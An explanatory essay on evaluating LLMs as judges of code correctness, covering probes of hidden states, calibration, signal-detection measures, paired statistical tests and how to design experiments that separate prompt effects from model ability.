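The answer probabilities look much more informative than the verdicts, but most of that advantage would disappear once they were converted to "accept" or "reject". A graded score nearly always has a higher AUROC than the verdicts made from it. If the scores for correct and incorrect programs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.82 allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 74%, which Qwen had already reached. For gpt-oss, which rejects half of its own working programs, the best possible cut-off would raise balanced accuracy on LiveCodeBench only from 63% to about 66%. The main problem was how these judges ranked programs, which changing the cut-off cannot fix.

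In a test on 498 programs, reasoning before answering raised gpt-oss's balanced accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8% and the AUROC for its probability of "Yes" from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning took about 1,100 extra tokens per program. The trained probes still did better than gpt-oss with reasoning on problems of the same kind as their training data.

### Does a successful probe show hidden knowledge?

The last column could mean that the model has more information about its code than its verdict reflects, but it also has several more ordinary explanations.

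A probe of the model's internal states may recognise hard problems instead of faulty programs. If nine of ten programs are correct for an easy problem and one of ten is correct for a hard problem, a score that gives every program for the easy problem 0.9 and every program for the hard one 0.1 gets a pooled AUROC of 0.90 without examining any code. Comparing only programs written for the same problem lowers the AUROC to 0.5, which is chance.

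Campos and colleagues made both comparisons, on problems available in Python, C++ and Java. They also trained a probe on the hidden state just before the model began to write, when there was no program to assess:

| What the probe had to go on | Qwen, all programs | Qwen, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
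| The problem and the program | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The same, in a new programming language | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

For Qwen, adding the program made almost no difference. For gpt-oss, the probe separated good and bad solutions to the same problem, but it lost most of that ability when the programming language changed. Predicting which problems a model will fail is useful for deciding what to test, but not for a mutation study like Li and Shin's, where a correct program and its mutant share the same problem.

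A probe also learns from labels that the model never gets. Campos and colleagues trained some probes to predict whether the model's *verdict* was right. For gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for the probability of the model's own answer. But gpt-oss wrongly rejected so many programs there that simply trusting every acceptance and distrusting every rejection would score about 0.81, calculated from the published rates. The probe's advantage may therefore come from learning this error pattern from its labels, rather than from detecting uncertainty in the model's internal states.

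On BigCodeBench, where fewer than half of gpt-oss's programs passed, the crude rule drops to about 0.48. The LiveCodeBench probe also scored 0.48 on BigCodeBench. The probe may have learned little more than a fact about the labels, namely that this judge is too strict on LiveCodeBench. However, the rule doesn't explain all the probe results, since it would score only about 0.52 for Qwen on LiveCodeBench, where the probe reached 0.70.

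Campos and colleagues also searched the hidden state for six directions that determine the answer, so that copying the values along them from one program's run into another's would also transfer the verdict. For Qwen, a probe on those six values was the best predictor of whether a verdict was right after a change of programming language (0.73, against 0.67 for a probe on the whole state). For gpt-oss, at the layers where copying worked over 90% of the time, the six values predicted correctness no better than values along random directions. Evidently, the values that control a model's answer don't necessarily indicate whether the answer is right.

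#### A direction for correctness

The best-known claim that language models internally represent whether code is correct comes from Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They paired correct and faulty programs for the same task, subtracted one program's hidden state from the other's, and extracted the main direction in which these differences varied. They score a new program by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

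Four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters then had to pick the one correct program out of four. On BigCodeBench, the direction picked the correct program 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 24% to 41% for the models' stated confidence. Choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest probability worked only 5% to 6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

That last figure needs caution because a direction could do well partly by recognising the style of a reference solution. The correct option was always the benchmark's own reference solution, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a large Llama model wrote the faulty ones, and the models evidently distinguished the two groups.

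When each model ranked ten of its own programs instead, that difference and most of the advantage disappeared. With a direction fitted on BigCodeBench, the top-ranked program worked less often than a random pick for all four models, though only by three to eight tasks out of 367. Directions fitted on a handful of invented tasks did slightly better than random for three of the four. The results on HumanEval were mixed. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the top-ranked program worked 85% of the time, against 65% for a random pick, but for OpenCoder, the direction fitted on HumanEval did worse than random. Ribeiro and Devanbu leave open whether the direction reflects an understanding of the code's logic or surface patterns.

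The follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), removed the differences in style by fitting directions on correct programs paired with mutants, which are copies that differ by one small fault. On BigCodeBench, such a direction separated new programs from their mutants with 83.3% accuracy. But it picked the correct program out of BigCodeBench's usual four only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A direction fitted on the usual faulty programs was right 56.7% of the time. On HumanEval the gap was small, with the two directions scoring 47.6% and 52.8% respectively.

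Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from its own mutant differs from judging independent attempts. This limits what any mutation score can show, including Li and Shin's score of 85. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested 576 combinations of ways to build and read the direction, and no single set-up was best across benchmarks and models. A single high probe accuracy may therefore depend heavily on the choice of set-up.

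A probe may also detect the model's own judgement of an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Because the two usually agree, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where they conflict. Four models answered questions about mathematics and film actors, then said whether they believed their own answers. Lu built correctness directions by contrasting right answers with wrong ones, then compared right answers that the model confidently rejected with wrong answers that it confidently endorsed.

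The directions usually gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model endorsed than to right answers, the opposite of what a direction that tracked the truth would do. When Lu applied directions fitted on mathematics to films, or the reverse, the wrong answers scored higher in all eight comparisons, even for directions fitted without any information about the model's opinions. The study didn't test code, and it deliberately selected cases where the model confidently disagreed with the right answer. But if code judges are similar, a probe that transfers well to new tasks may be detecting the verdict that the model would have given anyway.

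So the evidence that models hold information about correctness that their verdicts don't reflect is fairly weak. The strongest evidence is gpt-oss's 0.77 on programs for the same problem, but even that score is partly due to the labels. A fair comparison would also use the labels to improve the model's verdict, for example by fitting its cut-off on the same 1,024 labelled programs.

### When the probabilities are hidden

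Reading hidden states requires a model with open weights. Companies that serve closed models don't expose hidden states, and they often withhold answer probabilities too.

Repeated sampling can replace the probabilities. At temperature 1, the share of runs in which a one-token judge answers "Yes" estimates its probability of "Yes", and all the corrections above can use that share. But it takes about 190 runs of each program to tell one at 45% from one at 35%, if the gap must be twice its standard error. At temperature 0, repetition adds no information. At Li and Shin's temperature of 0.2, the three addition programs would get "Yes" in about 27%, 4% and almost none of the runs. Raising the observed odds to the power 0.2 recovers the original odds, except for a program that never gets a "Yes".

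If the model reasons first, the share instead measures how often the reasoning ends in acceptance, which is probably closer to what a user of the judge wants to know.

A separate method, sampling several *programs* and checking whether they agree, worked poorly here. Campos and colleagues measured how similar the hidden states were across a model's solutions to the same problem. For Qwen on LiveCodeBench, this similarity was no better than chance (0.50) at predicting whether the model had solved the problem, while the model's average "Yes" probability scored 0.88.

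Asking the model how confident it is takes only one call, but the answer can be badly misleading. When Ribeiro and Devanbu had Qwen2.5-Coder rate four HumanEval programs on a seven-level scale, the program it rated highest was correct only 7% of the time.

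## How should a test be designed to separate the prompt's effect from the model's ability?

Li and Shin scored GPT-3.5 only on faulty programs, and the one example they tried in the prompt also showed a faulty program. To explain their 52-point gain, a test would also need to score correct programs, try prompt examples of each kind, and include enough repeated runs to measure how much verdicts change by chance. It would work on closed models because it needs no access to probabilities or internal states.

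### One complete experiment

Take 300 programming problems, each with a correct program and a mutant. Half of the mutants have a changed operator and half have a missing statement. Running every mutant first and keeping only those that fail a test gets rid of the equivalent ones. The judge then sees the 600 programs one at a time, under seven conditions:

| Condition | What comes before the program |
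|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Format only | "Description: ... Code: ... Answer: 1 or 2", with no actual program |
| Accept | `larger` returns `max(a, b)`, answer 1 |
| Reject | `larger` returns `min(a, b)`, answer 2 |
| Accept, then reject | Both solved cases |
| Reject, then accept | Both solved cases, in the other order |
| Other fault | `larger` written as an if-statement with `return b` missing, answer 2 |

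The programs in the accept and reject examples differ by one word, so length and topic can't explain a difference in the examples' effects. In half the runs, the format-only text should read "2 or 1", so that neither digit always comes last.

The judge goes through all seven conditions twice, once answering with a single token and once giving reasons first. (For a model with hidden reasoning, the single-token version is meaningful only with that reasoning switched off.) This is a full factorial, or crossed, design because the judge assesses every program under every combination of example and answer format. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) used a full factorial design to study how models write code, testing 27 combinations of constraints on 164 problems with five models, for a total of 22,140 results.

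The conditions are useful because the possible explanations predict different patterns, compared with no example:

| If the example conveys | After "accept" | After "reject" | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer format | Fewer unusable answers, same error rates | The same | The same, and format-only text does as well |
| A preferred answer (label bias) | Fewer rejections of all programs | More rejections of all programs | Verdicts lean towards the later label |
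| A stricter standard | Little change | More rejections of all programs | More rejections of all programs, in either order |
| Better discrimination | Better separation of faulty from correct | The same | The same, in either order |

Only better discrimination should raise d'. Label bias and a stricter standard both lower c after a "reject" example, so d' and c can't distinguish them, but testing the "accept" example and the order of the pair can. Asking for reasons before the verdict provides another check, because a few hundred tokens of reasoning between the example and the verdict should weaken the effect if GPT-3.5 was mostly repeating the "2" it had just read. The effect should persist if the example led the model to apply a stricter standard.

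The other-fault condition shows whether the judge learns to look for the particular fault in its example or for faults in general. If it learns the particular fault, the ordinary "reject" example, which has a wrong operator, should help most with changed operators, and the example with the missing `return` should help most with missing statements. If it learns to look for faults in general, each example should help with both kinds.

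Real results will probably combine the effect of adding any example with the effect of which example is chosen. Suppose c is 1.0 with the format-only text, 0.7 after an "accept" example and 0.1 after a "reject" example. Adding an example lowers the threshold by 0.6 on average, and the choice of example shifts it 0.3 up or down from there. An experiment with only the "reject" example would show a drop of 0.9, with no way to tell how much came from each effect.

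The remaining 0.3 isn't purely label bias, because the two examples also contain different programs. Mislabeling an example would separate the program's effect from the label's, but it would also show the judge an incorrect verdict. A simpler check is to make "1" mean faulty in half of the runs, which separates a bias toward the digit "2" from a bias toward rejecting code.

### Rules for running it

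- Take the examples from problems outside the test set. Otherwise the judge may reuse a solution it has just seen.
- Draw several examples, say from ten different problems. One example may be unusually helpful or harmful, and acceptance ranged from 53% to 71% across the five that Ahmad and colleagues tried singly.
- Use the same programs in every condition, so that a batch of easy mutants can't pass for a good prompt.
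- Don't select programs by the model's own earlier answers.
- Count unusable answers separately in every condition, because any rule that turns them into verdicts can create a prompt effect.
- Don't lower the temperature to make the results look steadier.

The rule about earlier answers is the easiest to break with good intentions, and Li and Shin's gate breaks it. Suppose a judge rejects each correct program with a probability of 20%, whatever the prompt. If the experimenter keeps only the programs it accepted under the zero-shot prompt, the zero-shot false rejection rate is 0% by construction. The one-shot rate on the same programs will be about 20%, so the example will seem to have made the judge stricter even though it had no effect.

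The advice on temperature comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). For example, a model might answer one-token true/false questions with a chance of being right that varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the noise between reruns but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which rerunning can't reduce. Miller recommends using the answer probabilities where they are available and averaging several runs where they are not.

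With ten runs of each program and a different example in each run, the experiment takes 7 × 2 × 600 × 10 = 84,000 verdicts. Half of these are one-token answers, which take little compute. If the other half takes too much, testers should reduce the number of runs before the number of correct programs.

### Comparing two prompts on the same programs

Suppose the judge sees 300 correct programs once with an example and once without:

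| | Accepts with the example | Rejects with the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts without it | 249 | 21 |
| Rejects without it | 6 | 24 |

False rejections rose from 30 to 45, or from 10% to 15%. The verdict changed on 27 programs and stayed the same on 273. If the example made no difference, the 27 changes should have split about evenly between the two directions, but 21 were new false rejections and only 6 were corrections. Treating the two rates as if they came from different programs ignores the 273 unchanged verdicts and gives a p-value of about 0.06, which most researchers would call inconclusive.

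McNemar's test measures how surprising that split is. With b and c as the two counts of changed verdicts (this c has nothing to do with the decision threshold), the statistic is:

```
χ² = (b - c)² / (b + c) = (21 - 6)² / 27 = 8.3
```

This gives a p-value of about 0.004. The evidence looked weak only because the unpaired test did not use the pairing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models and found that the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

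*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the simple formula above and a variant called mid-p detect real differences more often than the exact version of the test. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compared three prompts for classifying documents, used the exact version because some of its counts were small. Here the exact version gives a p-value of 0.006, so the choice of version hardly matters.

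The test should be run separately on correct and faulty programs. If an example makes the judge reject 20 more faulty programs and 20 more correct ones, its total number of right answers stays the same. A McNemar test on right and wrong answers would then show no difference, even though 40 verdicts had changed from accept to reject.

Fourteen prompts also allow 91 pairwise comparisons, and four or five of these would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if every prompt were equivalent. The experimenter should choose a few comparisons in advance and correct for their number. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* uses the Holm correction, which tests the smallest of k p-values against 0.05/k, the next against 0.05/(k - 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

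#### Resampling by problem

McNemar's test doesn't apply to d', which combines two rates, but a bootstrap can give a confidence interval for the change in d' between the two prompts. Each bootstrap sample draws 300 problems at random, with replacement, from the original 300, and keeps each problem's correct program, mutant and verdicts together. The middle 95% of the changes in d' across several thousand samples is the interval.

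Resampling single verdicts instead would make the interval too narrow, because repeated runs of one program aren't independent, and several mutants of one problem aren't either. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error about 1.9 times as large on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, and three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage. Li and Shin's 2,400 mutants came from only 164 problems in six languages, so they contain much less information than 2,400 unrelated programs would.

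### How many problems are enough?

The answer depends on how many verdicts change, in either direction. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Rearranged for the number of programs, it becomes:

```
n = 7.85 × (share of verdicts that change) / (difference to detect)²
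```

| Difference in false rejections | Share of verdicts that change | Correct programs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 157 |
| 5 points | 15% | 471 |
| 3 points | 10% | 872 |

The same numbers apply when the test measures the detection rate on mutants. With 300 problems and 15% of verdicts changing, the experiment would usually detect a shift of about 6 percentage points. A couple of dozen mutants would have been enough to detect a gain as large as Li and Shin's.

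The share of changed verdicts is a guess until someone runs a pilot. A small share makes a small difference more convincing, and in the video study a gain of 3 points with few changed answers was better evidence than one of 3.5 points with many. Small samples are also weaker than they look. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, calculates that even a three-to-one split needs about 30 changed verdicts before a test will reliably detect it. (The free program G*Power does these calculations, and *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains which settings to use.)

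Changes in d' take more data to detect than changes in a single rate. With 300 problems, a detection rate of 85% and a false rejection rate of 10%, the margin of error on d' is roughly ±0.26. If the errors under two prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the smallest change in d' that the experiment would usually detect is about 0.4. The earlier projection for GPT-3.5 gave the stricter judge a d' of 1.2 and the better judge a d' of 2.3, so the experiment would easily distinguish them. It would usually miss the differences of 0.1 or 0.2 that many prompt studies find.

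Averaging over several runs helps when rerun noise is large. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how far apart two typical models' scores on HumanEval's 164 problems must be for the difference to be significant. The gap must be 11 points in an unpaired comparison of single runs, 8 in a paired comparison of single runs, and 2 to 4 in a paired comparison averaged over many runs.

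### How much of the variation comes from the prompt?

Suppose a judge sees four faulty programs under three wordings of the same prompt, many times each, and rejects them in these shares of runs:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Program B | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Program C | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Program D | 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
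| Average | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The programs differ in how easy their faults are to see, and the wordings differ in how readily the judge rejects. Their effects don't simply add up, since the wording makes no difference to A and a large one to D. And unless the share is 0% or 100%, the same program under the same wording gets different verdicts on different runs. The total variance of a single verdict is the sum of these four components, here in squared percentage points:

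| Component | Variance of one verdict | Contribution to the error of the average: 300 programs, one wording | The same with five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 500 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Prompt | 67 | 66.7 | 13.3 |
| Item-by-prompt | 33 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Rerun | 1,900 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 2,500 | 75 | 16 |

The last two columns come from dividing each component by the number of times the experiment samples it. With N programs, P wordings and R runs of each combination:

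```
error variance = item/N + prompt/P + (item-by-prompt)/(N × P) + rerun/(N × P × R)
```

The prompt accounts for under 3% of the variance in single verdicts but about 89% of the error in the average, because testing more programs doesn't reduce the prompt's contribution. With one wording, the margin of error on this judge's average detection rate is about ±17 points, but the usual formula gives ±6 because it leaves out variation between wordings. Running the same wording ten times would barely help, while using five wordings would reduce the true margin to about ±8. These margins apply when the test is meant to measure how the judge performs across wordings of this kind. If only one wording will ever be used, the prompt component is irrelevant.

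#### What recent studies measured

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance into a part due to the test items and a part due to the prompt. The study altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, a set of mathematics problems and HumanEval without changing the right answers. The alterations included typos, stray quotation marks and line breaks, added personas, and paraphrases. Prompt sensitivity accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single type of alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

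They ran each altered question only once, so the variance they assign to the prompt also includes the item-by-prompt and rerun components. They rightly call it an upper limit, but it can be far above the prompt's actual share. With many wordings and one run of each, this method would attribute 80% of the variance in the invented example to the prompt, although the wording and its interaction with the programs account for only 4%. The problem should be smaller for Claude, which ran at temperature 0.

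*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes separate terms for all four components, as well as for temperature and the choice of judge. In one application, three models judged whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. The choice of judge contributed 44% of the error variance in the average, and the wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%. Another 12% came from the wording affecting judges differently, so a prompt that is neutral for one judge may not be for another. In the safety task and a political labelling task, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

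On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Messing found that the prompt terms made up only 2.7% of the error variance. This low figure is not directly comparable with Romanou and colleagues', because it is a share of the error in an average over 200 questions and four wordings, while theirs is a share of the variance in single answers. The edits also differ, since Messing used only careful rewordings that kept the answer format the same. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies ran on until the length limit cut them off. Scoring those as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%, which is a strong reason to count unusable answers separately.

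Collecting more data with one judge and one wording can make the usual error bars less reliable, because they narrow around the wrong value. When Messing simulated scoring chatbot contests this way, the nominal 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time at 2,000 contests.

A test should separately measure how often verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun, even at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* gave four judges the same pairs of answers ten times each, with the prompt, model version and temperature fixed. Between any two runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% there, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 9.7% on another benchmark. Gemini's changes all came from 12.5% of the comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

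Gemini was choosing between two answers, not judging code, but if a code judge is as unstable, about 15 of its verdicts on 300 programs will change even when the prompt stays the same. A study that reports only how many verdicts change under a new wording will count those 15 as a prompt effect. McNemar's test handles them properly because random changes go in both directions. Running the condition without an example at least twice is still worthwhile, because it shows directly how many verdicts change under an identical prompt.

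The instability largely averaged out over a whole benchmark. In ten runs, no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed, and the close rankings were uncertain mostly because the number of user requests was limited. Rerun noise is therefore unlikely to explain a large shift in a judge's average rejection rate.

### Which score counts as the model's ability?

The judge still has a different d' for every prompt. Suppose five wordings give 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.4. There are at least four defensible ways to draw a conclusion about the model from these values.

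A company that has already built its code reviewer should use the score under its own prompt, because only that score describes the product. For comparing models, using one fixed prompt takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but the prompt may happen to suit one model better than another.

The average, 2.1, is a fairer basis for comparison when many people will write their own prompts, but it depends on which prompts count as reasonable. Messing requires all versions to keep the same task or criteria, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. That rule seems about right for code, and it excludes a prompt that adds a speed requirement.

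For a judge, it is also better to calculate d' for each prompt and then average than to pool the verdicts first. Suppose a strict prompt and a lenient one each give a d' of 2, with thresholds c of -1 and 1 respectively. Pooling their verdicts gives a detection rate of 74% and a false rejection rate of 26%, for a d' of only 1.3. The drop comes from mixing the two thresholds, since the model discriminated equally well under both prompts.

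The worst score, 1.8, suits someone who can't control the prompt and for whom a failure would be serious. If ability means what the model can do under a suitable set-up, every honestly measured score is a lower bound on it. The highest score is then the most informative and the worst is a loose bound, although Romanou and colleagues cite an argument by Cao and colleagues that the worst score is more informative than the average. The worst score also gets worse as researchers try more prompts, so it means little without the number they tried.

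Testing each model with its best prompt comes closest to measuring ability rather than performance, so it suits the question of whether GPT-3.5 could recognise a faulty program at all. The tester has to put equal effort into finding a prompt for every model in a comparison, and choose the prompt on different programs from the ones used for the final score.

#### Why the best score on the test is too high

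Suppose ten wordings are equally good, with a true balanced accuracy of 70%, and an experimenter tries them all on the same 200 programs. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Some of that luck is common to all ten wordings because they share the programs. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the part that differs between wordings has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best wording will score about 73.5%. With a hundred wordings, the best will score nearly 76%, but neither gain will carry over to new programs.

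Messing applies the same calculation to leaderboards. Meta reportedly tested 27 private versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and published only the best result. If one LLM judge with one prompt did the scoring instead of users, picking the best of 27 equally good entries would add about 56 points on the site's rating scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the gain to 32 points.

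Choosing the best wording and scoring it on the same problems inflates its score, so a test should choose the wording on one half of the problems and report its score on the other half. A program and its mutant must stay in the same half. Reporting the minimum creates the opposite bias, because the worst of ten equally good wordings will score about 3.5 points too low. Romanou and colleagues report the largest drop within each group of alterations, so part of each drop probably comes from picking the lowest of several noisy scores.

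Choosing a code judge's prompt by balanced accuracy may only find the prompt with the best decision threshold, which calibration could provide without a prompt search. Choosing by d' or AUROC avoids this.

### Are stronger models less sensitive to the prompt?

*GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a task far from judging code, generating networks of nodes and links that met given conditions. The models answered 800 instructions under four kinds of prompt, with and without solved examples and with and without step-by-step reasoning. Quality scores ran from 0 to 1.

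The gap between a model's best and worst prompt was 0.05 to 0.07 for the three weakest models, under 0.02 for two models in the middle, and 0.04 to 0.05 for the three strongest. Sensitivity to the prompt tends to fall as capability rises, but capability explains only 40% of the variation, and the confidence interval for the slope just reaches zero. The dip in the middle is also less clear than these ranges imply, because they include only two of that tier's five fully tested models, which Wei and colleagues call its "stable" part. Another of the five, Qwen3.5-35B, gained 0.052 from examples with written reasoning, so it is as sensitive as some of the weakest models.

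Their averages combine effects in opposite directions. Solved examples raised quality by 0.069 on networks from real domains such as chemistry, where they supplied knowledge that the instructions lacked. The examples lowered quality by 0.034 on instructions that combined several conditions, perhaps because the models copied features of the example. A model can therefore be only slightly sensitive to the prompt on average and still depend heavily on it for particular kinds of problem.

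*Brittlebench* provides similar evidence. Averaged over types of prompt alteration, the largest drop was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.1 points, more than the small Qwen3-4B, which lost 4.6. Typing errors and similar damage to words lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. In a separate test, letting Claude reason step by step made it more accurate but reduced its loss from such damage only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

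A stronger judge can look steadier even if a prompt moves its threshold just as far. Suppose a new wording lowers c from 0 to -0.5:

| | False rejections before | After | Detections before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, d' = 1 | 31% | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| Strong judge, d' = 4 | 2% | 7% | 98% | 99% |

The strong judge changes few verdicts because few programs lie near its threshold. On subtler faults, its d' might also be 1, and the same wording would then affect it as much as it affects the weak judge. Results from short functions with obvious mutants may therefore be weak evidence of how steady a current model's verdicts are when it reviews a difficult patch.

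Current models still occasionally fail on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, written in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every variant in a group, on every run. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 8 to 80 points.

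Random errors alone would cause some of that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. So a lower consistency score doesn't by itself show that a question's wording matters. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved images, which a code judge isn't given.

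This scoring method would still be useful for verdicts on code if a judge got credit only when, under every wording, it accepted the correct program and rejected its mutant. Otherwise, a judge that rejects everything would get credit for being perfectly consistent on mutants.
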